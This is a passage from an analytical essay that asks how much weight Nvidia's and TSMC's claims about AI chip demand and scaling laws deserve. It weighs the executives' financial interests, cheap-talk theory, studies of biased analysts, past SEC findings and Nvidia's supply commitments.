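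Wei said he had spent three or four months talking to TSMC's customers, who design the chips, and to their customers, including all the cloud service providers. He asked the cloud companies what they used AI for, and they showed him evidence that it was helping their business and financial returns. One hyperscaler told him that AI was bringing more customers to its social media and software. He also checked their finances and found them "very rich". In answer to a later question, he said he had also asked about electricity, and that TSMC had looked at the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems.

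Wei's account is better evidence than an ordinary sales forecast because he needed to know the truth before he spent the money, and he asked the companies that would pay for the chips instead of relying on the chip designers. It makes it quite likely that in early 2026 the largest cloud companies wanted more chips and could afford them.

But the cloud companies also had a stake in what they told TSMC. Wei said they had been contacting TSMC directly to request capacity. If they overstated their needs, TSMC would build more factories and chips would be easier to get, while TSMC would bear much of the cost of any excess. One of them told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that he should ignore everything else, which a buyer short of chips would want him to believe.

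The answer about electricity was also a little too reassuring. Wei's contact said the cloud companies had been working on power supply for five or six years, so since 2020 or 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so those early plans can hardly have anticipated how much power AI data centers would need by 2026.

The finding that the cloud companies were rich also left out weaker buyers such as neoclouds and AI labs. They buy or rent a lot of computing too, and many depend on outside money. The consulting firm Gartner expects 80 percent of neoclouds to face collapse or a takeover in the coming years, according to onvista.

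In the check Wei described, he asked whether AI was already paying off. A cloud company could truthfully say yes because models it already had were improving its advertising or recommendations. The check therefore did not cover scaling laws, since a yes would not show whether a model trained with ten times the computing would be worth ten times as much. In October 2025 he had similarly pointed to rapid growth in the number of tokens AI services process, which measures how much people use the models. When Hariharan asked how long the good times could last, Wei said he did not know, though AI looked to him as if it would go on for many years.

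By July 2026 TSMC had raised its spending plan for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion. When Hariharan asked how the company decided how much to build, Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, so each gives him an ambitious number.

Honest forecasts can add up to more than the whole market. If two cloud companies each expect to win 60 percent of a new market and plan their chip purchases accordingly, together they are planning for 120 percent of it. Wei said that TSMC therefore makes its own judgment rather than simply adding up customers' requests, and he admitted that this judgment might be wrong.

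TSMC had also started checking whether customers would be able to use the chips. Wei said in July that the company was following the progress of AI data centers, including the buildings and the racks, to make sure its chips did not end up in storage. By October it was sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States. Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)* reported that TSMC had so far seen no reason to slow down.

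In July TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, but Wei said the schedule would depend on the market. TSMC's annual budget is a better guide to what the company believes, because it spends that money within months.

On 15 October Wei said that demand was "still far above our capability today to supply", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*. TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent in dollar terms and left its capital spending budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

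Wei also said that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027. This conflicts less with ASML's optimism the day before than onvista suggested, because Wei was worried about consumer electronics, where rising component prices were hurting demand. He had given a very similar warning in January, when TSMC expected sales to grow by close to 30 percent in 2026, and the year turned out much better than that.

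### How much the agreement adds

These companies get much of their information from the same few buyers, so their agreement is weaker evidence that demand will last than it would be if each had studied the market separately. OpenAI, for example, is a customer of both AMD and Broadcom and also uses Nvidia's chips. TSMC manufactures chips for all three designers, and ASML sells machines to TSMC.

If OpenAI decides that it will need more computing in 2028, Broadcom might raise its forecast, TSMC might plan more capacity and ASML might get an order for another machine. An investor would then hear three chief executives report strong demand that came from one company's decision. Nvidia's forecasts influence its suppliers' forecasts in a similar way, since it is a major customer of both TSMC and the memory makers.

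As a rough illustration, suppose an executive is twice as likely to report strong long-term demand if that demand is real as if it is not. Someone who started at even odds and heard five independent reports would double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, or about 97 percent. If all five executives were repeating the same buyers' plans, their reports would count for little more than one, and the probability would be about 67 percent. The suppliers' reports probably justify a figure in between, but I would put it closer to 67 percent.

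The suppliers share an interest as well as their sources. AMD and Broadcom want to take business from Nvidia, but neither gains if customers decide they need fewer chips overall. AMD has also given some buyers an extra reason to order. Meta and OpenAI each received warrants, which are rights to buy AMD stock, for up to 160 million shares, depending partly on how many chips they buy, according to Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD’s Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026). AMD also invested $1 billion in Meta and agreed to buy $2.5 billion of Anthropic's stock when that company went public. AMD's orders therefore show how much computing these customers want when the supplier offers something in return. By contrast, Wei said in July that TSMC did not finance its customers or their customers.

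The agreement makes it less plausible that Nvidia alone was exaggerating demand for AI chips. Broadcom's quarterly AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year, to $16.7 billion, and AMD's data center revenue nearly doubled, to $8.5 billion. Those were completed sales to companies that could have bought from Nvidia.

TSMC's site visits provide more independent evidence, because an inspector can see whether a data center has walls and a power connection, regardless of its owner's forecasts. The visits help address Tan's worry that chips might arrive before customers can use them, but they provide no evidence about whether the scaling laws will hold, because a finished building doesn't show whether the next model trained in it will be much better than the last.

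## The case that Nvidia's interest makes its word weak evidence

A skeptic can accept that demand for AI chips is real and still give little weight to what Nvidia's executives say about scaling, without accusing anyone of lying. The skeptic's first reason is that the company and its executives gain a lot when other people believe that more computing will keep making AI better.

### What Nvidia and its executives gain

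Nvidia depends on data centers for about 93 percent of its revenue, which was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Its gross margin of about 75 percent is unusually high, and it reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter. If customers had bought 10 percent less for their data centers, Nvidia would have lost about $10.8 billion of revenue and, at the same margin, about $8 billion of profit, because its spending on research and staff would have stayed much the same.

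Persuading a customer to build one more gigawatt of data center could also be worth more than twice as much to Nvidia as it was with Hopper chips. On the August 2026 call, Nvidia put its revenue opportunity per gigawatt at about $18 billion with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, the newest generation. Huang said a gigawatt now costs about $60 billion in all, up from perhaps $30 billion five years ago, so Nvidia hopes to collect around two-thirds of the total. The $40 billion figure is for a customer who buys nearly everything Nvidia offers, including general-purpose processors and networking equipment, and many will buy less.

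Faster chips make Nvidia more dependent on its customers' demand for computing. Kress said on the same call that Vera Rubin does 30 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor, Grace Blackwell Ultra. If that were true of everything customers do, which is unlikely, work that once needed a gigawatt of Blackwell systems, worth $25 billion to Nvidia, would need only a thirtieth of a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, worth about $1.3 billion. Nvidia would need customers to want almost 19 times as much computing to bring in the same revenue. A smaller speedup would give a smaller multiple, but Nvidia would still need customers to believe they will have a good use for far more computing, and the scaling laws are one of the main reasons to believe that.

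Almost all of Huang's personal fortune is in Nvidia shares. Gerut (2026), in *Jensen Huang holds $52.5 million less in Nvidia stock than he did*, put his stake at 811.2 million shares, worth about $123.1 billion on 2 December 2026. A 1 percent change in the share price makes him about $1.2 billion richer or poorer. The count excludes about 59 million shares owned by his charitable foundation, from which he gains nothing personally. Kress and her family's trusts held about 4.4 million shares in March, which would be worth roughly $670 million at the December price.

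Executives' pay also gives them a stake in Nvidia's sales and share price. According to Nvidia's (2026) proxy statement to shareholders, cash bonuses for fiscal 2026 depended on revenue. Performance-based share awards depended on operating income over one year and on the return on Nvidia's shares over three years, compared with the S&P 500 index. About 96 percent of Huang's target pay was tied to such measures, none of which depended on whether executives were right about AI. The top revenue goal was $160 billion, and Nvidia took in $215.9 billion, so the executives earned the maximum bonus.

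Some skeptics also point to insiders who sold shares while Nvidia was talking up demand. Quartz's *Jensen Huang starts selling Nvidia stock* reported that Huang had sold about six million shares for over $700 million under a plan that began in mid-2024, and that in June 2025 he began selling under a second plan that could bring in up to $865 million. He adopted the second plan in March 2025, the month he made his hundredfold claim at the GTC conference.

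This is weaker evidence than it looks. Executives use such plans to schedule sales in advance, so that they cannot pick a date after hearing private news. The two plans together covered about 1.4 percent of Huang's holdings, and Gerut found no notice of a planned sale after October 2025. His directly held shares fell by 345,748 between September and December 2026 for reasons not given in his filings, but that is a tiny part of the total. A much larger transfer in March 2026, worth $10.7 billion, was a gift from two family trusts to another, according to Business Standard's *Huang, wife transfer 59 mn Nvidia shares worth $10.7 bn*.

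Mark Stevens, an Nvidia director, sold more, about $947 million worth of shares by 18 September 2026. He began selling five days after the company forecast 70 percent growth, and had no pre-arranged plan. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Board Member Cashed Out Nearly $1B Just Before Huang Scandal* (2026) stresses that nobody has established any wrongdoing. The sales are little evidence of what Stevens thought about scaling, because he kept most of his stake, about 27.5 million shares, and a wealthy 66-year-old has ordinary reasons to diversify.

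### From belief to share price

A lab that expects a much better model from ten times the computing power will plan a larger cluster. It buys the chips or, more often, rents them from a cloud company that buys them. Nvidia then reports higher revenue and raises its forecast, and investors pay more for its shares.

Investors can also sell Nvidia's shares without waiting for orders to fall, as they did after DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia had not announced any canceled orders, but its shares fell because investors had changed their minds about how much computing AI would need.

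Investors' beliefs about AI also affect how many chips Nvidia's customers can afford. Kress said in August that the leading AI labs were growing faster than their own finances could support. She said venture capitalists had put over $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that about 70 percent of such money goes to computing. By those figures, roughly $280 billion of the six-month total goes to computing, some of it to Nvidia's competitors. The investors had to be persuaded that AI would keep improving, or at least keep selling. Nvidia also owns stakes in several labs, so it gains when investors value those labs more highly.

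But talk does not reliably move the share price. On the February 2026 call, Huang repeatedly said that "compute equals revenues", while investors were worried about the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to spend that year. Nvidia's shares rose at first but gave up most of the gain and ended less than 1 percent higher, according to Gizmodo's *‘Compute Equals Revenues’*. In August the company forecast growth of about 70 percent for the next fiscal year, compared with the 44 percent analysts had expected, and the shares rose about 8 percent overnight, Observer reported. Investors seem to have cared more about a forecast they could later check than about a slogan, though other news also differed between the two quarters.

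Nvidia's share price depends on much besides AI, and it can fall sharply when nothing about scaling has changed. When Huang resigned over two extramarital affairs, the shares fell more than 12 percent in early trading, which put Nvidia on course to lose about $500 billion in value, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

Limited supply also restricts what Nvidia could gain right now by exaggerating. Nvidia cannot make enough chips to fill its orders, and Huang said in August that without that constraint growth would be "a lot higher" than 70 percent. If customers became slightly less enthusiastic about scaling, Nvidia would probably sell just as many chips next quarter. The effect would come later, in prices and in orders for 2028 and beyond, though investors would react much sooner.

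### The argument, premise by premise

The skeptic's argument can be set out as follows.

1. Nvidia and its executives gain when customers and investors believe that scaling continues.
2. If scaling were continuing, the executives would say so.
3. If scaling were slowing, the executives would very probably still say that it was continuing, because they would have a strong motive and would risk little.
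4. When a speaker would say the same thing whether or not it was true, hearing it gives a listener little reason to change their mind.

It follows that Nvidia's statements about scaling are weak evidence that scaling continues.

The figures above make it hard to deny that Nvidia gains from the belief that scaling continues, and nobody doubts that executives would pass on good news. The fourth premise depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if scaling continues than if it doesn't. If executives would almost certainly make the statement in both cases, the ratio is close to one and the statement is weak evidence, however confident they sound.

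Most of the disagreement is therefore about what Nvidia would say if scaling were slowing. Nobody can observe this directly, but its executives have often responded to unwelcome news. They answered the plateau reports by pointing to two other ways of scaling, and DeepSeek's cheap model by pointing to the chips needed to run it. In August 2026 Arcuri asked whether free, open models might hurt the large labs that buy so much computing. Huang replied that use of both the open models and the labs' own was "skyrocketing" and that nearly all open models run on Nvidia. Kress presented even the memory-chip shortage, which was about to cut Nvidia's margins, as a sign of surging demand.

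Each of these answers may have been correct, but a listener who knows only that Nvidia expects strong demand cannot tell which of these things has happened. The broad use of "scaling laws" makes a favorable answer even easier to give. An executive with three or four laws to choose from could see one weaken and still sincerely say that scaling continues.

Nvidia also describes its chips differently depending on the question. Kress called them durable when explaining why lenders could safely finance them. Huang said that customers "want to race to the next generation as fast as they can" when explaining Nvidia's growth. These can both be true, since a cloud company can buy new chips for its most demanding work and rent out the old ones more cheaply. But whether the investment pays off depends a good deal on the old chips' resale value, and Nvidia benefits from optimism about both the chips'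 durability and the demand for new ones.

The investor Michael Burry has made a related objection to the evidence Nvidia now prefers, its customers' profits. Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. A cloud company that buys $40 billion of chips records a cost of about $6.7 billion a year if it spreads the cost over six years, but $10 billion a year if it spreads it over four. According to Observer, Burry estimated in November 2025 that the cloud giants would understate this cost by $176 billion through 2028. If Burry is right, the widening margins that Kress cited in August partly reflect an accounting assumption. The companies would receive the same cash from customers either way, so the objection affects her claim about profit more than her claim about revenue.

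The third premise is weakest in assuming that Nvidia's executives can say only one thing. They can also stay silent, add qualifications or give details that others can check. A pure salesman might have avoided Huang's concession in November 2024 that pretraining was "not enough". A skeptic would reply that the concession did him little harm, because he was about to offer two more reasons to buy chips. A plainer concession, such as saying that customers should delay a purchase until researchers understood the new models better, would be much stronger evidence of candor.

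### Why some cheap talk is still informative

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an interested speaker can communicate. In their model, one person knows something and sends a message to another, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, meaning the speaker faces no extra penalty if it is false. The listener knows exactly how the speaker's interests differ from their own.

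Suppose the right amount for a customer to spend on chips is between zero and $100 billion, with every amount equally likely. Only the supplier knows the right amount. The supplier always wants the customer to spend $10 billion more than is right, but no more, because a customer who badly overspends may go bankrupt or stop buying. Each is worse off the further spending is from the amount they want, and doubling the gap more than doubles the harm.

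The supplier cannot credibly name an exact figure. If the customer believed it, the supplier would add $10 billion. If the customer expected this and subtracted $10 billion, the supplier would add $20 billion, and so on until the figure meant nothing.

A vaguer message can work. Suppose the supplier says only "low" when the right amount is below $30 billion and "high" when it is above. The customer responds to "low" by spending $15 billion, the middle of that range, and to "high" by spending $65 billion. If the right amount is $20 billion, the supplier wants the customer to spend $30 billion. That is closer to $15 billion than to $65 billion, so the supplier honestly says "low". If the right amount is $40 billion, the supplier wants $50 billion and honestly says "high". At exactly $30 billion, the supplier wants $40 billion, which is equally far from both, so the dividing line has to fall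 there. If the customer tried to set the line at $50 billion, a supplier who knew the right amount was $45 billion would still say "high", and the customer could no longer rely on the message.

The supplier can still convey some information because its interests partly align with the customer's. It wants somewhat too much spending, but would rather see a small purchase than a ruinous one. The further apart their interests are, the less it can credibly convey. If the supplier wants the customer to overspend by $20 billion, the dividing line between "low" and "high" drops to $10 billion, so the supplier rarely says "low". At $25 billion or more, no message is credible, and the customer does best to ignore the supplier and spend $50 billion, the average. Even when the gap is smaller, the model also has an outcome in which the customer ignores the supplier and the supplier has no reason to choose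 its words carefully.

This describes a word like "intact" fairly well. An honest "high" in the first example covers everything from $30 billion to $100 billion, so the customer learns that the right amount isn't tiny, but not whether to double the budget. How much Nvidia can communicate depends on whether it would prefer its customers to stop buying at some point. A supplier who wanted as many orders as possible this quarter, whatever happened to the buyers, would say "high" every time. Nvidia expects to sell to the same few companies for many years, so it has some reason not to want them to waste money. But its executives also benefit from this year's revenue, and a customer who overspends may take several years to find out.

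The model covers only one conversation. If people can later compare a statement with what happened, a speaker who exaggerates may lose their trust, and so has some reason not to. That reason is much weaker for a claim about scaling that doesn't name a model, a measure or a date than for a revenue forecast, which investors can check within months.

### How interest biased other experts

Research on stock analysts and drug companies provides some evidence of how much people slant their testimony when they have something to sell. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied the analysts in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999). When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank underwrites the sale by organizing it and finding buyers. The bank's analysts may then recommend the stock to investors. They probably know the company better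 than most outsiders do, but the bank also wants to please the company and win more of its business.

Michaely and Womack studied companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991, and about 200 "buy" recommendations that analysts issued within a year of the offerings. Over the following year, the stocks that analysts at the underwriting banks recommended did about 18 percentage points worse than those that unaffiliated analysts recommended. At most of the underwriting banks, analysts' recommendations also did better when another bank had taken the company public, which makes it less likely that the underwriters simply employed worse analysts.

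Investors did discount the underwriters' advice, but too little. In the days around a recommendation, share prices rose by a little under 3 percent if it came from an underwriter and by over 4 percent if it came from someone else. So people who know about a conflict of interest may still not allow enough for it. Anyone can also test an analyst's "buy" by looking up the share price a year later. Nvidia's remarks about scaling can rarely be tested so clearly, so listeners have less chance to learn how much to discount them.

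Medicine has a larger body of evidence. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. They wrote the review for Cochrane, which combines medical research to guide treatment. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies reached a favorable conclusion, we would expect about 67 of 100 sponsored studies to do so.

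The sponsored studies were generally at least as good as other studies by the usual standards of research quality, and they were more likely to keep patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. A company can get favorable results without careless work, for example by testing its drug against a weak alternative or publishing its successes more readily than its failures. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less closely than other studies' conclusions did.

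This is closer to what happened on Nvidia's calls than a simple lie would be. Huang's cluster sizes and Kress's figures for OpenAI's users may have been accurate, but they did not measure scaling, so a listener could trust the numbers and still be wary of the conclusion.

Neither study measures how biased Nvidia is. Nvidia might be more biased than the groups studied, because an executive answering a question about AI research faces fewer constraints than analysts, who have to choose among many stocks, or drug companies, which have to satisfy regulators. But the bias in both fields was only partial, and the work still contained information even though nearly everyone had an interest of some kind.

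### Nvidia and the cryptocurrency miners

Nvidia has been in trouble before over what it told investors about demand. In 2017 people were buying its gaming chips to mine cryptocurrency, or earn digital coins by running large numbers of calculations. Miners buy many chips when coin prices are high and may stop suddenly when prices fall, so investors wanted to know how much of Nvidia's growth depended on mining.

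In a May 2022 order, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found that Nvidia had failed to disclose in two consecutive quarterly reports for fiscal 2018 that cryptocurrency mining was a significant part of the growth in its gaming revenue. The company had information pointing to this, and analysts had been asking about it. Nvidia had also said that mining was driving sales in another part of its business, which gave the impression that gaming was largely unaffected. The company paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. That was about five hours of its fiscal 2018 revenue, so the penalty alone would be a weak deterrent.

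Cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018, and that November Nvidia forecast much lower revenue than analysts expected, partly because shops and distributors had too many unsold gaming chips. Its shares fell almost 19 percent the next day. Shareholders sued, alleging that Nvidia and Huang had knowingly understated how much of the company's revenue came from miners. An economic consulting firm working for the shareholders estimated the understatement at about $1.1 billion over 15 months.

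A district court in California dismissed the suit, but an appeals court revived it in 2023. Nvidia then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether shareholders could rely on an outside expert's estimate at such an early stage, before seeing the company's internal records. The justices heard the case in November 2024 and dismissed Nvidia's appeal in December without deciding the question. That left the appeals court's decision in place and sent the suit back to the district court, where the shareholders still had to prove their allegations. The Supreme Court's dismissal was not a finding that Huang had misled anyone.

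The SEC's order supports the skeptic's case in one respect. Nvidia reported its gaming revenue correctly but gave investors the wrong idea of where the growth came from. The claim that orders for AI chips are rising because of the scaling laws is the same kind of explanation, and Nvidia could again be right about how much it is selling but wrong, or less than forthcoming, about why.

The SEC case is a limited precedent for doubting Nvidia's claims about scaling. The SEC faulted Nvidia for leaving something out of two reports from nine years ago, and investigators could compare those reports with what the company knew about its own sales. Nvidia has no internal record that would settle whether pretraining still scales. Nvidia was also hurt when the miners stopped buying, so its executives should have learned that misjudging demand can be expensive.

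### What the law does and doesn't punish

American law makes it much riskier to misreport last quarter's revenue than to be too optimistic about the future. Auditors examine a company's annual accounts. The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and under a 2002 law they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Nvidia therefore has a strong reason to be accurate when it says that it took in $115.8 billion.

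The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies' forecasts. Shareholders generally cannot win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even without adequate warnings, they have to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The protection does not cover financial statements, and it applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act.

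Congress had a sensible reason for treating forecasts differently. Even careful forecasts often turn out wrong, and if shareholders could win a lawsuit each time, executives would stop making forecasts and investors would know less. A company doesn't have that excuse for reporting false past revenue, because it could have checked the figure.

This is why Nvidia's earnings calls open with a warning. In August 2026 Hari told listeners that executives might make forward-looking statements, that results could differ materially, and that they should read about the risks in the company's filings. The law requires roughly this kind of warning for spoken forecasts. The warning applies to a prediction of 70 percent growth and to Huang's expectation that demand will grow even faster.

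Kress's statement that "the three scaling laws remain intact" describes the present, so the 1995 law's protection for forecasts may not cover it. But a shareholder who sued over it would have to show that it was false, that it mattered to investors, and that Kress knew or recklessly ignored the truth. The claim's vagueness probably protects Nvidia better than the 1995 law does, because Kress had not said what measurement would show that a law was no longer intact. Courts also often treat general optimism as something no reasonable investor would rely on.

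The skeptic can therefore say that Nvidia's executives run little legal risk when they talk about scaling. They do run some risk to their reputations, especially when they make a specific forecast such as 70 percent growth. Kress raised that forecast to about 75 percent in November, according to NDTV Profit, and investors can judge it when the fiscal year ends in January 2028. But it is a forecast of sales, so Nvidia could meet it even if scaling slowed, or miss it because a memory supplier fell behind.

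### An interested witness can still be right

None of this shows that Nvidia is wrong. People often have an interest in saying true things, and a company that grew rich because AI improved with more computing will say that it did. Nvidia's interest is a reason to give its word less weight, but it doesn't support the opposite claim. A reader who thinks scaling is 70 percent likely to continue should not drop below 70 percent after hearing Nvidia agree, just because Nvidia sells chips. That would make sense only if the reader thought executives were more likely to praise scaling when it was failing, and the timing of their statements is at most faint evidence of that.

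Nvidia is also well placed to know some things that outsiders don't. It sells to nearly all the leading labs and plans its products years ahead around what they expect to need. Nvidia (2026) said in its November release that it was working with Anthropic to design future systems that suit Anthropic's models. It also trains its own models, called Nemotron. Its engineers would probably notice fairly early if the labs lost interest in large training runs.

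Nvidia knows less about how well the training runs are working. A lab has to tell its supplier how many chips it wants, and perhaps what kind of calculations it will run on them, but it can keep the resulting loss curve private. Huang's best evidence on pretraining in November 2025 was the message from Hassabis, which suggests that Nvidia relies partly on what its customers tell it here.

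## The case that Nvidia's commitments back its words

Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, which makes its statements harder to dismiss as mere talk, as skeptics do. If customers lose interest, it may have to pay for a lot that it cannot use. Economists call this kind of action a costly signal, because it would be expensive for someone who did not hold the belief it suggests. A defender of the company can add that Nvidia knows more than almost anyone about what cloud companies and AI labs plan to buy. Because it is well informed and is risking its own money on growth, it deserves more trust than a salesman with nothing at stake.

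### What Nvidia can see

"We know what our offtake is," Huang told analysts in November 2025, meaning how much Nvidia's customers will buy. There are good reasons to believe him. Customers need land, electricity and a building to use AI chips, and Huang said in August 2026 that they often have to secure these two or three years ahead. Nvidia helps some customers find sites, so it learns about their plans early.

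Nvidia also had purchase orders, which are firmer evidence than plans. On the August call, it reported orders for Vera Rubin from every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and system maker. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was adding 2 million Nvidia processors over about two years. Nvidia sells to both Amazon and Microsoft, so it can see demand from both, while Amazon has to guess at Microsoft's plans. Nvidia's view is still incomplete, because Google trains its models on its own chips and Anthropic buys many of its chips through Broadcom.

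Huang said that he was giving investors, customers and suppliers the same numbers, with everyone "on the exact same song sheet". If he was, the forecast is more credible. An executive may want investors to hear a high number, but suppliers who hear it will build factories and expect Nvidia to buy what they make. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience can sometimes keep a speaker honest with the first. Outsiders can't hear what Huang tells suppliers, but they can see at least the total of the contracts that followed.

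### How earlier forecasts turned out

When Nvidia first reported $500 billion of visibility, in October 2025, it had already shipped about $150 billion of that, leaving $350 billion to ship by the end of 2026.

Over the next four quarters, Nvidia's data center revenue was about $334 billion. If the company meets its forecast for the current quarter and data centers again provide 93 percent of revenue, the total for all five quarters will be about $455 billion. That total overstates the success a little, because the current quarter includes January 2027, which the $500 billion did not cover, and data center revenue includes older chips and some other products. Allowing for both, Nvidia still seems likely to beat the figure by roughly $50 billion.

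The visibility Nvidia described was real in the sense that customers went on to take the chips. The figure was also closer to a minimum than a best guess, since Kress had said in November 2025 that it would grow.

Nvidia's quarterly guidance has been cautious too. In August 2025, for example, Nvidia forecast revenue of $54 billion for the following quarter (NVIDIA, 2025) and then took in $57 billion. The table shows four recent forecasts but leaves out the one for the quarter to April 2026.

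| Quarter ending | Forecast | Actual revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $54.0 billion | $57.0 billion | +5.6% |
| January 2026 | $65.0 billion | $68.1 billion | +4.8% |
| July 2026 | $91.0 billion | $96.2 billion | +5.7% |
| October 2026 | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion | +7.3% |

Each forecast came with a range of plus or minus 2 percent, and revenue exceeded the top of that range every time. The forecasts were therefore biased, but toward understatement rather than the exaggeration that the skeptic worries about. Nvidia has a commercial reason to forecast low, since investors like companies that beat their guidance. The record shows that Nvidia does not exaggerate when investors can catch it within three months, but it is less useful as a guide to claims that investors cannot check.

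The company has almost no record of forecasting further ahead. On the August 2026 call, Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein recalled that its outlook had grown from $500 billion over two years to $1 trillion over three. Rasgon estimated that the new forecast of 70 percent growth in fiscal 2028 added about $200 billion more.

The gap between 70 percent and the 44 percent analysts had expected is worth about $110 billion on this year's likely revenue. In November the forecast rose to 75 percent, which Tom's Hardware attributed to stronger demand and to extra manufacturing capacity that Nvidia expected to secure.

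Kress said in August that the five largest hyperscalers would probably invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of a little over 60 percent. Nvidia forecasts faster growth than that, so it would need a larger share of their budgets or faster growth in sales to other customers. Neither is far-fetched, and Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscalers nearly tripled over the past year.

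### From $50 billion to $390 billion

Nvidia's supply commitments rose to nearly eight times their size in the year to October 2026, while its quarterly revenue doubled. The commitments stood at $50.3 billion at the end of October 2025, according to a copy of Nvidia's commentary hosted by Boardroom Alpha, a financial data site. They reached $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, then $119 billion in April, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October.

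Memory accounts for most of the increase since April. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026) reported that the July total included up to $160 billion of memory, some of it under an agreement with SK hynix.

Nvidia also publishes the year in which the commitments fall due. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives the July schedule.

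| Commitments as of | Rest of FY2027 | FY2028 | FY2029 | FY2030 and later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | $92 billion | $87 billion | $88 billion | $12 billion | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $69 billion | $203 billion | $92 billion | $26 billion | $390 billion |

Nvidia's supply commitments for fiscal 2028 more than doubled in three months, from $87 billion to $203 billion. When Nvidia gave its forecast in August, Kress told analysts that the supply commitments gave the company confidence in its growth, and Huang said it had enough supply to grow 70 percent. But Nvidia would need very roughly $200 billion of goods to grow that much, and it had committed to less than half of that for fiscal 2028. It may have had informal promises from suppliers, or parts due earlier that it meant to hold over. Still, it announced the forecast before it had signed for most of the supply.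 It then signed, as one would expect if its executives meant what they said.

The dollar figures also exaggerate how many more parts Nvidia is buying. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" in August and said prices would rise further in 2027. If the price of a memory chip doubles, the dollar value of a commitment to buy the same number of chips doubles too.

Rising prices also give a buyer a reason to sign early even if it has doubts about demand. Some of the $390 billion is therefore a bet that memory will stay scarce. That bet is related to a bet on AI demand, since AI data centers are causing much of the shortage, but a company could make it with less confidence in its own sales than you would infer from the total.

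### What $203 billion would buy

Nvidia's revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 was $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion. With the $130 billion it forecasts for the last quarter, the year comes to about $424 billion. Growth of 75 percent would bring fiscal 2028 to about $741 billion.

The company expects a gross margin of 72 to 73 percent that year. At 72.5 percent, the goods it sells would cost 27.5 percent of revenue:

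$741 billion × 0.275 = $204 billion

Nvidia has committed to buy $203 billion of supply in fiscal 2028. It appears to have promised to pay for nearly everything it would need to meet its forecast, more than a year before the forecast period ends.

The close match is partly a coincidence, because the two figures cover different things. The cost of goods sold includes shipping, tariffs, warranties and factory support staff, much of which would not appear among supply commitments. The commitments also include manufacturing capacity for future products, which Nvidia may not sell until later. And Nvidia will surely sign more contracts during the year.

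Timing makes a bigger difference, because a company records the cost of a part when it sells the finished product, which may be months after it buys the part. Nvidia had $31.6 billion of inventory in July and is probably adding more. It has commitments of $69 billion for the current quarter alone, but the goods it expects to sell in the quarter will cost it only about $37 billion. If all $69 billion were for parts that arrived on schedule, Nvidia would carry about $32 billion of them into fiscal 2028.

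The comparison is therefore rough, but it shows that the forecast and the contracts are consistent. If anything, Nvidia has arranged for more supply than 75 percent growth requires, perhaps because it hopes to grow faster or wants a reserve for the following year.

### How sure does Nvidia have to be?

Nvidia could lose a lot of money if it has committed to buying too much. If its revenue did not grow in fiscal 2028, the goods it sold would cost it about $117 billion, roughly $86 billion less than it would have promised to buy. If it could neither cancel the extra purchases nor use them later, the loss would slightly exceed its operating income for the latest quarter. At the end of July it had about $99 billion in cash, debt securities and publicly traded shares, far less than it has promised its suppliers, so it is relying on future sales to pay them.

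But Nvidia would survive, because its margins are high. If its revenue stayed flat and its margin didn't change, it would still have a gross profit of over $300 billion before writing off any parts.

High margins also mean that Nvidia doesn't have to be very confident of demand to place a large order. It expects to spend about $27.50 on goods for every $100 of sales. On that purchase, it gains $72.50 if the product sells and loses $27.50 if it doesn't and the parts are worthless, so it makes money on average as long as the chance of a sale is above 27.5 percent. For a computer maker with a 10 percent margin, the chance would have to be above 90 percent.

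This applies to the last parts Nvidia orders, since it can be much surer of selling the first. An executive who thought 75 percent growth was only about as likely as not could still reasonably sign contracts for all $203 billion. The commitments are good evidence that Nvidia's executives do not privately expect demand to collapse before early 2028, but weaker evidence that they think the forecast is safe.

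The skeptic's third premise was that Nvidia would say the same thing whether or not scaling was slowing, because it would risk little by doing so. Nvidia's contracts are fairly good evidence against this for the narrower claim that demand will grow. Executives who expected orders to fall would be foolish to add $271 billion in purchase commitments in six months, however much they wanted to impress investors.

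### Getting out of the contracts

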